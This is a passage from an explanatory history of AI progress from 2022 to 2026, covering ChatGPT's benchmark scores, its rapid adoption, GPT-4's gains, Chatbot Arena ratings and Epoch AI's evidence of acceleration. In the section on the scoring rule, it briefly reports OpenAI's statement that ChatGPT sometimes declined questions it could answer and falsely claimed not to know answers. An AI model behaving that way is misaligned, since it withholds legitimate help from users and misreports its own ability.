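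The zero-shot results for two of the tests, SQuAD 1.1 and MNLI-m, moved in opposite directions. In SQuAD 1.1, the model answers questions about a passage, and the correct answer is always a short phrase from that passage. MNLI-m requires the model to judge whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
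| SQuAD 1.1 | 89.0 | 78.2 | 65.7 |
| MNLI-m | 45.5 | 63.7 | 67.9 |

From text-davinci-002 to gpt-3.5-turbo, the score fell by 23.3 points on SQuAD and rose by 22.4 on MNLI. The average of the two barely changed, from 67.3 to 66.8. Looking only at the average would hide both changes, and looking at only one test would suggest a large overall decline or gain.

#### How the scoring rule affects a chat model

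The fall on SQuAD does not have to mean that the later models understood passages less well. Evaluators usually score SQuAD by comparing the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference answer. Recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that the model included. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "They signed the treaty in Paris", the usual scoring program ignores "the" and counts five words, one of them correct. Precision is 20%, recall is 100% and F1 is 33%. The reply scores zero under exact match, a stricter rule. A reply of just "Paris" would score 100% on both measures.

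A few extra words per answer can produce a difference as large as the one in the table. If a model always gave the correct three-word answer but added three other words, its precision would be 50% and its F1 score 67%, close to gpt-3.5-turbo's 65.7.

ChatGPT had this habit. In its launch post, OpenAI called the model "often excessively verbose" and attributed this partly to contractors, who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. The post lists two other faults that would lower a test score. Training the model to be cautious made it decline some questions it could answer correctly. It could also claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly, but a benchmark normally uses only one wording of each question.

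Answer format could also explain part of the rise on MNLI. The test has three permitted answers, so random guessing scores about 33%, and text-davinci-002 scored only 12 points above that. If an older model often replied with something other than one of the three labels, a newer model that followed the instructions better would score higher even if it understood the sentences no better.

A more lenient rule, such as accepting any reply that contains the correct phrase, would remove the penalty for wordiness but also reward a model for listing several possible answers. Evaluators can more reliably distinguish formatting problems from lack of ability by reading a sample of the replies marked wrong, or by asking for the answer in a fixed form and checking whether the model complied.

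Some of the loss on SQuAD may still have been real, like the alignment tax that OpenAI had measured on GPT-3. Fu and colleagues believed that tuning had reduced the GPT-3.5 models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. They thought text-davinci-002 had lost part of this ability, text-davinci-003 had regained some of it, and ChatGPT had lost nearly all of it in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation. They based this ordering on researchers' collective experience in the first days after the launch and warned that it lacked strict statistical support. Their broader point, that the untuned GPT-3.5 model code-davinci-002 held the best results on many benchmarks, rested on published papers. Few members of the public could have used that model comfortably.

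### What ChatGPT's makers said about its ability

Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people behind ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said that the models' raw abilities "as assessed by standard benchmarks, don't actually differ substantially". In his view, ChatGPT was more accessible and usable, and better at inferring what a user wanted.

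Schulman did not say which benchmarks or earlier models he meant. The HumanEval scores and the nearly flat average of SQuAD and MNLI support his statement, but the separate results on those two tests do not. His statement is most plausible if it refers to overall performance across many tests. He was in a good position to know, because OpenAI could test ChatGPT internally before anyone else could easily do so. He also said that in OpenAI's "limited evaluations" before the launch, the model seemed a bit more factual and safer than others.

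Jan Leike told Heaven that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. InstructGPT had been available that long, but its January 2022 model belonged to the GPT-3 series. The first models in ChatGPT's own series, GPT-3.5, reached the API between March and July, so developers had been able to use that series for between four and nine months when ChatGPT launched. Heaven describes the January model as a version of GPT-3.5 in his article, a mistake that OpenAI's naming made easy. Leike's main point still holds, since developers had access to the new base model well before the public had ChatGPT.

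Leike also called the change "amazing progress" in another sense, because OpenAI had made the model better at doing what people wanted. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, described the technical changes as modest. The team started from the same language model as InstructGPT, used a similar method, added some conversational data and adjusted the training. He said they did not want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance", but that the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

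Fedus gave no measurement of this impact. If Schulman was right that standard benchmarks hardly changed, the improvement must have been in something those benchmarks did not measure. Not everyone at OpenAI had seen the improvement before the launch. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who told Forbes in February 2023, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to the same Forbes report, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised products, and returned to it only after those failed to catch on inside the company.

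### Conversation went untested

SQuAD, MNLI and HumanEval score a model's single reply to a single prompt. ChatGPT's users could follow up to point out an error, add a detail they had forgotten or ask for a shorter version, and Schulman thought this back-and-forth helped them get what they wanted.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's first reply satisfies the user half the time, and each follow-up request fixes half of the remaining failures. After two follow-ups, 87.5% of users would have what they wanted, but the model would score 50% on a test that stops after the first reply. A second model that also satisfied half of users with its first reply, but could not use corrections, would get the same score. Nobody published the real figures for the models of 2022.

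Developers could imitate a conversation with the older models by pasting the earlier exchange into each new prompt. Latent Space described this approach with GPT-3 as unreliable and dependent on a lot of extra software, and called ChatGPT the first good chat model. That was one enthusiastic writer's judgment within days of the launch, but it concerns conversation, the skill that OpenAI's new training data targeted.

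OpenAI's launch post also compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's answers to a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT responded that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the new model, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT caught such mistakes. It illustrates a change that a user would notice immediately but that tests of reading comprehension or programming would not measure.

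The scores are therefore good evidence against the idea that ChatGPT's reception was due to a sudden, large improvement in OpenAI's models on standard tasks in November 2022. They do not reliably show that ChatGPT was no better than what developers already had. They are also scores for gpt-3.5-turbo, which was released in March 2023, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times. Even perfectly accurate scores for the launch model would not show how much of the reception was due to better conversation and how much to ChatGPT being a free website that anyone could open.

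Outside researchers can no longer fill the gap by testing the older models in long conversations. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI told developers using text-davinci-003 and other older completion models to move to a replacement by 4 January 2024.

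## Winter 2022–23: why ChatGPT's reception was so sudden

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release and somewhere between 30 million and 100 million by the end of January 2023. Its scores on standard tests, however, were close to those of models OpenAI already sold.

### The adoption record

Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced the first figure to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it, but pointed out that Altman was being imprecise and had a product to promote. Someone who signed up, asked one question and never came back may well have counted as a user.

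The figure of 100 million is an outside estimate by the investment bank UBS. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), UBS relied on data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which showed about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double December's level. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) puts the bank's December figure at 57 million users. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, distrusted these numbers because Similarweb bases its estimates partly on data from browser extensions. He preferred the New York Times' figures of more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day, which came from two people with knowledge of the matter.

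The Pew Research Center found that 14% of American adults, or about 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT by March 2023. The worldwide total was therefore probably well above 30 million by then, but this doesn't settle the figure for January. OpenAI did not announce 100 million users until November 2023, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Hits 300 Million Users*. That seems to have been a weekly count, which is normally lower than a monthly one, so it is compatible with either estimate.

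Many reports called ChatGPT the fastest-growing app in history, though the UBS analyst had said only, "We cannot remember an app scaling at this pace." Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach an estimated 100 million users. But news outlets had promoted the game for months before its release, whereas Korzekwa found no articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch. Even on the lower estimate, ChatGPT gained 30 million users in its first two months without advertising.

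### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's employees expected far fewer people to use ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* reports that most guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users in an internal poll, and that colleagues called one person's suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes another account of a betting pool on the first week's users, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that Altman said afterwards he would have expected about a tenth of the reaction.

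They had some reason for doubt. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that people who tested ChatGPT weren't sure what to talk to it about. About 50 friends and relatives of the team tried a prototype, and Liam Fedus recalled to The Verge that roughly 10% used it every day.

That last figure was a fairly good guide to how often the public would use ChatGPT. Going by UBS's numbers, about 13% of January's users visited on an average day. The prototype test was small and Fedus was working from memory, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI misjudged how many people would try ChatGPT more than it misjudged how often they would return.

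The employees also had a different reference point from the public. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the company had already trained GPT-4 and was much more excited about it. Even so, she said, the team worried in the final week that ChatGPT wasn't good enough. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who work with these models all the time forget how surprising they can be to outsiders.

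### Five possible causes

ChatGPT was free during its research preview, which would not have affected its benchmark scores but may have made people more willing to try it. OpenAI paid the computing cost, which Altman put at "single-digit cents" per chat. The saving for a curious person was small, and not having to enter payment details or think about the cost of each question may have mattered more.

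People also didn't need to know how to program to use ChatGPT. Altman's launch tweet linked to a page where anyone in a supported country could open an account and start typing. This greatly increased the number of possible users without changing the model's answers.

A third cause was that users could hold a conversation with ChatGPT. In an example from OpenAI's launch post (2022), a user pastes in faulty code with a vague question, and ChatGPT asks whether that is the entire program. The user replies that it is only part and describes the problem, without pasting the code again. Beginners could therefore start with a poor question and still get help, which made a first visit more likely to succeed. Tests that score a single reply would not measure this benefit.

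The conversations were also easy to share. John Schulman told Heaven that screenshots of ChatGPT filled his Twitter feed in the days after the release. Kahn reports that in the first 24 hours people used it to debug code and write a recipe for chocolate-chip cookies, asked it medical questions and requested a script for an episode of *Seinfeld*. Screenshots showed both the request and the answer in ordinary language, so they gave other people ideas for what to ask. That may have solved the problem Brockman had noticed among the testers.

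Screenshots also made the model look better than it was, because people could try several requests and post only the best result, while a benchmark normally counts every answer. Altman similarly said that language models are "impressive but not robust" and that people notice the weaknesses after seeing the models a hundred times. But failures spread too, and an absurd answer could attract new users as easily as a clever one. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* describes the tweets of the first week as "sometimes-great, sometimes-troubling entertainment".

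Finally, many people were already interested in generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Image generators such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E had become popular during 2022. *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022) introduced ChatGPT as the next success from the company behind DALL-E. This interest gave ChatGPT an audience without changing the model. It also affected the timing of the release. According to the Forbes report that Willison quotes, OpenAI revived its shelved chatbot partly because tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were becoming popular.

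### How easier trial speeds up adoption

A small calculation shows how such changes can turn slow growth into a sudden rise. It is a version of a model of how new products spread that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Some people try a product after hearing about it independently, for example in the news, and others try it because a user shows it to them. Let n be the share of possible users who have already tried it. Each week, n increases by:

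new users = c × (a + b × n) × (1 − n)

Here a is the share of people who hear about the product independently each week, b is the number of people each user shows it to each week, and c is the chance that someone who hears about it tries it. The last factor, 1 − n, excludes people who have already tried the product.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million possible users. Each week 0.2% of them hear about it independently, and each user shows it to two people. If trying it requires payment and some technical knowledge, perhaps only 5% of those who hear about it will try it. If it is free and takes a minute, perhaps 50% will. The chatbot gives the same answers in both cases. All these figures are invented.

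| Time since launch | Users if 5% try it | Users if 50% try it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 weeks | 46,000 | 1.5 million |
| 8 weeks | 114,000 | 22.6 million |

The easier product has ten times as many users after one week and almost 200 times as many after eight, because each additional user tells other people. The harder product grows about 10% a week and takes more than a year to reach 22.6 million. Someone who saw only the two growth curves might conclude that the easier product was far more capable.

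The other causes fit into the same formula. Existing interest in AI raises a, because journalists cover the launch and more people notice. Answers that are easy to share raise b, and helpful dialogue probably does too, since people are more likely to recommend something that worked for them. ChatGPT grew faster at the start than the chatbot in the example, reaching a million users in its first week, so many people must have heard about it almost immediately. In 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, still gave word of mouth as a reason for ChatGPT's growth, according to TheWrap.

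### Earlier systems with some of the same features

#### Similar models that were harder to try

OpenAI's Playground was a web page where people with an API account could type a prompt and read the model's answer without any programming. OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for accounts a year before it released ChatGPT. In November 2022, Playground users could choose text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained by much the same method as ChatGPT. But the audience remained small. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI projected total revenue of just under $30 million for 2022.

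Murati called the technology in the API and in ChatGPT "fundamentally the same", apart perhaps from a small difference in training, but said the public's reaction was "totally different". The two models came out in the same month, so interest in AI was also roughly the same for both. This comparison is good evidence that the way OpenAI offered the model mattered. We can't tell from it which difference mattered most, because the Playground charged by the amount of text, was designed for developers and didn't offer a model tuned for conversation.

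Companies that built writing tools on GPT-3 had already made language models easy for non-programmers to use. One of them, Jasper, used a version of GPT-3 adapted for marketing, according to The Decoder's *AI content platform Jasper raises $125 million*. Jasper (2022) reported close to 100,000 paying customers after two years, a tenth as many as the users ChatGPT gained in five days. Price is the most obvious difference between the two, but a paying customer is also much more committed than someone trying a free website, and Jasper sold mainly to people who wrote for work.

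Sacra's investor research report *AI writing goes enterprise* describes freelancers and small businesses replacing $50-a-month subscriptions to the AI writing tools Jasper and Copy.ai with ChatGPT, which was free or, from early 2023, $20 a month for the premium version. These customers had already used a language model, so they weren't simply reacting to the novelty. They may have switched for the price, the better model or both.

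Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, that had drawn great public curiosity after one of the company's employees claimed it was sentient, but few people could use it. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* (2022) describes how Google opened a registration queue in August 2022 and began by admitting small groups of Android users in the United States. They could use only guided demonstrations, one of which allowed conversation only about dogs. Opening the same demonstrations to everyone might not have produced a reaction comparable to ChatGPT's, because the guided format ruled out most of what people later enjoyed doing with ChatGPT.

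DeepMind, another laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback but kept it private for safety reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Popular Science reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called ChatGPT's techniques "not particularly innovative" and said that Google, Meta and about six startups had very similar models. LeCun worked for a competitor, and the public couldn't check his claim while the companies kept their best chatbots private.

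#### Free chatbots and demos that did not catch on

Meta released a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022. Any adult in the United States could talk to it on a website, and its model had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3 (Meta AI, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). It could remember earlier conversations and search the internet, which ChatGPT could not do at launch. Meta collected 70,000 conversations in the first few days. Xu, Ju and colleagues later released about 353,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share them (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). These averaged about 18 messages each, so many people who tried BlenderBot talked to it for a while, but it never attracted a mass audience.

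BlenderBot is the strongest evidence that being free and easy to use was not enough for a chatbot to succeed in 2022. It was available in only one country, but its model was probably the more important difference from ChatGPT. Meta built it on OPT-175B, an open model that had disappointed researchers familiar with GPT-3.5.

There are two other explanations, and they conflict. LeCun said that BlenderBot was "boring because it was made safe" (quoted in Tiku, 2023, *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*), while Fortune (2023) recalled a wave of bad press about incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial replies. Both could be true if most conversations were dull and journalists wrote about the exceptions. In Meta's early data, users who gave feedback flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate and 1.36% as nonsensical, but only a quarter of participants gave any.

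Meta released Galactica in November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out, so public interest in AI was much the same for both. Galactica was a language model for science with a free online demo. It could summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. Scientists soon found that it also produced false and biased text. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) notes that LeCun complained about the hostile response after Meta closed the demo.

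ChatGPT also made things up, but it stayed online, probably in part because people judged it by a different standard. Meta had presented Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview. Agarwal told Heaven that factual errors matter much more in a search engine than in a "playful chatbot". Galactica also didn't offer ChatGPT's kind of dialogue, and nobody knows how many people would have used it if Meta had left the demo open.

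### Why the causes cannot be fully separated

ChatGPT combined free access with a much better model than the public could have tried in earlier free chatbots. The failures of BlenderBot and Galactica suggest that free access alone wasn't enough to succeed with the public, and the small audience for the Playground suggests the same about a good model.

Nobody can say how much each feature contributed, because OpenAI introduced nearly all of them at once, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI could have measured the effect of price by charging for ChatGPT in only some countries, and the effect of dialogue by giving some users a version that answered only one question at a time, but it published no such experiment. Its later $20 subscription didn't isolate the effect of price either, because the free version remained available.

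Even perfect experiments couldn't establish a unique way to divide the growth among its causes, because the causes strengthen each other. In the example above, suppose that only 5% of people who hear about the chatbot try it, which gives 114,000 users after eight weeks. If ten times as many people hear about it independently, it has 1.1 million users instead. If each user shows it to ten times as many people, it has 2.5 million. If both happen, it has 22.6 million. Separately, the two changes add a total of about 3.4 million users. The other 19 million appear only when both changes happen, so any division of them between publicity and sharing would be arbitrary.

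### How beliefs and forecasts moved

Google searches for OpenAI rose about 15-fold after ChatGPT's release, to roughly the level of searches for Samsung, according to *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Harlan Stewart, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Before the release, Americans had usually searched for OpenAI less often than for Blockbuster Video, a shop chain that closed in 2014. Afterwards, they also searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift.

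Attention to AI as a whole grew less and had started growing earlier. Worldwide searches about AI roughly tripled between the announcement of DALL-E 2's test version in 2022 and February 2023, a period that includes the rise of both image generators and ChatGPT. Searches about AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, had been growing for two years, and Stewart saw no clear effect from either product.

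Organisations also acted as though something important had changed. Many schools banned ChatGPT because they feared cheating, and Google reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google already had LaMDA, so it was probably alarmed more by the public's response to ChatGPT than by what the technology could do.

Surveys are less direct evidence of what the public believed. Pew found that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, so most knew it only by hearsay, if at all. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that early users were disproportionately male. Pew also found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but people can become more worried about AI without changing their minds about how capable it is.

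Expert forecasts come closer to measuring beliefs about capability. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Between the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved by only one year. ChatGPT may have contributed to the change, but so may GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the surveys can't separate their effects.

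Some people who followed AI research closely said ChatGPT had changed their intuitions more than their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. One had already seen other language models and barely changed their estimate, but found that an early arrival now felt much more real. Another still expected general AI at about the same time, but thought narrower systems would transform schools and workplaces sooner than expected. These were comments in an online discussion, so it's unclear from them how common such reactions were. They are consistent with the test scores, because people who already knew what GPT-3.5 could do had learned little about its abilities from ChatGPT, but had now watched millions of other people discover them.

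## 2023–24: GPT-4, talk of a slowdown and faster measured progress

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Most of what was new in ChatGPT had been the tuning and the product, whereas GPT-4 was a very different model in nearly the same product. Subscribers used it on the same website and in the same chat format. In its launch post, OpenAI said that the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from its original training and that RLHF did not improve its exam results.

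### GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) reports both models' results on exams written for people. The table shows each model's approximate percentile among human test-takers. A model at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of them.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for American lawyers) | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
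| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| GRE quantitative (graduate school admission) | 25th | 80th |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 99th |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th |

On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, so GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes. Writing exams were the exception, with both models getting the same GRE writing mark and 2 out of 5 on a school exam in English literature. Open-ended writing and brainstorming had made up more than half of InstructGPT customers' requests, so many users may have seen the least improvement in the tasks they cared about most.

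GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the ECI, and the lower end of its 90% range is 120.8. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113.0, with a range from 105.1 to 117.6. The ranges do not overlap, so the improvement was almost certainly real. It was also large, since the first model in Epoch AI's data to score 13 points above GPT-4 was OpenAI's o1, released 21 months later.

The size of the gain depends on which versions are compared. GPT-3.5 Turbo's November 2023 version scores 118.2. An Epoch AI analysis that extended the index to older models put the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022 at 118.6, with a very wide range, and GPT-4 at 125.8, a gap of only 7 points. METR's time horizons fit the larger figure better. GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a person about 36 seconds, and GPT-4 could complete tasks that take more than five minutes, an increase of about three doublings. At five ECI points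 per doubling, that would be roughly 16 points.

### How people compared the two models

OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 launch post that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle" in casual conversation, but appears once a task is complex enough. Sam Altman said GPT-4 seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it, according to Fortune (2023).

Achiam and colleagues also compared the models directly. They took 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and the API, got one answer from each model, and asked labellers which answer the user would have wanted. The labellers saw the answers in random order and did not know which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of prompts, but on only 61.1% when the other model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version optimised for chat. The second figure is probably closer to what a ChatGPT user would have experienced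 on switching.

Few ChatGPT users could switch to GPT-4, because OpenAI offered it only to paying subscribers, who had a usage cap, and to developers who joined a waitlist. Anyone would have noticed the model's ability to read images, but OpenAI had not yet made that feature public.

People who followed AI closely reacted more strongly. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, suggests that GPT-4 may have mattered more to insiders than ChatGPT, because GPT-3.5 was useful mainly as a proof of concept. Organisations including Duolingo, Khan Academy and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products. Soon afterwards, an open letter called for a six-month pause in frontier AI research. But informed opinion was divided, and The Conversation published a commentary on GPT-4 under the heading "evolution not revolution".

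### Why preference votes shrink a gain

A seemingly modest win rate of 70% is compatible with a move from the 10th to the 90th percentile, because a better model can only win votes on prompts where it has room to do better. If someone asks for the capital of France, both models answer correctly, so the labeller's choice may be close to random.

Let W be the overall win rate, e the share of prompts that are too easy to separate the models, and h the better model's win rate on the rest:

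W = 0.5 × e + h × (1 − e)

If half the prompts are too easy to show a difference, a W of 70.2% requires an h of 90.4%, meaning that GPT-4 won about nine in ten of the remaining prompts. If a quarter are too easy, h is 76.9%. Because h can't exceed 100%, at most about 60% of the prompts could have been too easy.

We can't tell from the overall figure which of these cases is right, and GPT-4 might have had the same 70% chance on every prompt. But results from a website called Chatbot Arena suggest that its advantage varied a great deal with the task. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as judge.

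| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Programming games in Python | 96.7% |
| Database queries | 73.3% |
| Poetry | 66.7% |
| Travel itineraries | 58.3% |
| Film recommendations | 53.3% |

With only 30 prompts per topic, the difference between poetry and travel could be due to chance, but the difference between game programming and film recommendations is far too large for that. Someone who mostly asked for film recommendations would have had good reason to think the two models were about equal.

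Prompts collected from users may also favour the older model because people tend to stop asking for things that have failed before. People had written OpenAI's test prompts for the models they already had, so tasks that only GPT-4 could do were probably rarer in the sample than they would be in prompts from people used to GPT-4.

#### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023, publicly ranks models using this kind of comparison. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one before the site reveals the models' names. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

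The ratings use a formula from chess known as Elo, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Turned round, it converts a win rate p into a gap in ratings:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10( p / (1 − p) )

GPT-4's 70.2% win rate corresponds to a gap of 149 rating points, and its 61.1% against GPT-3.5 Turbo to a gap of 78. In the worked example, the 90.4% win rate on the harder half of the prompts corresponds to a gap of 390 points, so including the easy prompts shrinks the gap by more than half. Easy prompts also limit how large the gap can get. If half of all prompts are too easy to separate two models, a model that wins all the rest still wins only 75% overall, which puts it 191 points ahead. Further improvement would not increase its lead over that opponent.

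In classic Elo, each result moves the two players' ratings a little. The Arena's researchers later switched to fitting all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same logistic shape and gives better statistical estimates.

Visitors to the Arena preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 by about the same margin as OpenAI's labellers did. A copy of the June 2023 table on Hugging Face (2023) lists GPT-4 at 1227 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1130. That 97-point gap implies that GPT-4 would win about 64% of votes between the two, close to the 61.1% OpenAI had measured. Votes and knowledge tests can rank models differently. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Instant was rated 1156, above GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it scored 61.3% on MMLU and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70.0%.

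### What sways the voters

Voters can also miss real differences between models. Chiang and colleagues took 160 Arena votes between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked two graduate students to judge the same answers after spending three to five minutes per pair checking the facts with a search engine. The original voters had preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76.3% of the time, while the students preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. This raises the gap from about 200 Elo points to between 270 and 370. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

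OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's internal tests of factual accuracy. A user who doesn't check an answer benefits from that improvement without noticing it.

Voters do see how long an answer is and how it looks. The evaluators in *Style Over Substance* (2025) rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. LMSYS, the group that ran the Arena, tried to measure the effect of style on its rankings in *Does style matter?* (2024). Users had asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS refitted the ratings with extra terms for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each term measures a proportional difference, so 20 extra tokens count for far more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token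 one.

Length had the strongest effect, with a coefficient eight times that of lists, the next strongest feature. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The two models are almost level on the ECI, at 126.9 and 126.5. In this case at least, controlling for style brought the voters' ranking close to the ranking from tests.

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. An answer may be longer because it works through the problem properly, in which case the correction removes some real quality along with the padding. LMSYS said that separating the two would require randomised trials.

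*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) points out that rankings based on a single average rating also assume all users have the same preferences, when people want different things. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so the Arena measured little of the back-and-forth that made ChatGPT popular. Preference votes are still good evidence of what people notice, but they don't reliably measure how much a model has improved, especially on difficult work.

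### The slowdown reports of late 2024

After GPT-4, measured progress at the frontier was slow for more than a year. GPT-4o, the record holder in May 2024, scored only 2.6 ECI points higher than GPT-4, released 14 months earlier.

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the leading AI companies were struggling to improve their models. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Its sources were OpenAI employees, some of whom doubted that Orion was reliably better at programming. One explanation was a shortage of new high-quality text to train on. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who had done much to promote training ever larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up models'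 initial training had plateaued. Altman responded on social media that "there is no wall".

Later scores support the report about Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6, about 11 points above GPT-4. In Epoch AI's extended index, GPT-4 is about 21 points above the largest InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, although InstructGPT's error range is more than 30 points wide.

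OpenAI was also developing reasoning models alongside Orion. It had released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, two months before these reports. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and its developers train it heavily with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The full version of o1, released in December, scored 142.7. The frontier had risen almost 14 points in the seven months since GPT-4o, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and the June 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reports of a slowdown appeared in the middle of that rise. When GPT-4.5 came out, it scored five points lower than a model that OpenAI had been selling for two months.

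### Epoch's evidence of an acceleration

Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, fitted one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that had set a record between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen reasoning models that had set one since o1-mini. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year and the reasoning line rises 14. The reasoning line also starts almost five points above the other in September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

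Two lines will always fit past data at least as well as one, so a better fit does not prove that there was a break. To address this, Epoch AI tested how well eight candidate curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, in a report of April 2026. The candidates included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one bend, and several curves that steepen over time.

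Epoch fitted each candidate to the results available up to some date and used it to predict the results of the following six months. It then added the next result, refitted the curve and predicted again, and so on to the end of the data. The main measure was the root mean square error:

error = √( average of (predicted score − actual score)² )

A curve that is too flexible tends to do badly on this test, because it fits random variation in the early data and predicts that the same pattern will continue. Epoch also checked whether dropping any one result would change which curve performed best, and repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways. One of these corrected for how more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

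It ran the test on four measures of capability:

| Measure | Sign of acceleration |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | Yes |
| An index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index from WeirdML V2 | No |

The two separate lines did best overall on the first three measures, showing a sudden step up and then a trend two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. The three measures also overlap, because the ECI includes METR's results and mathematics benchmarks.

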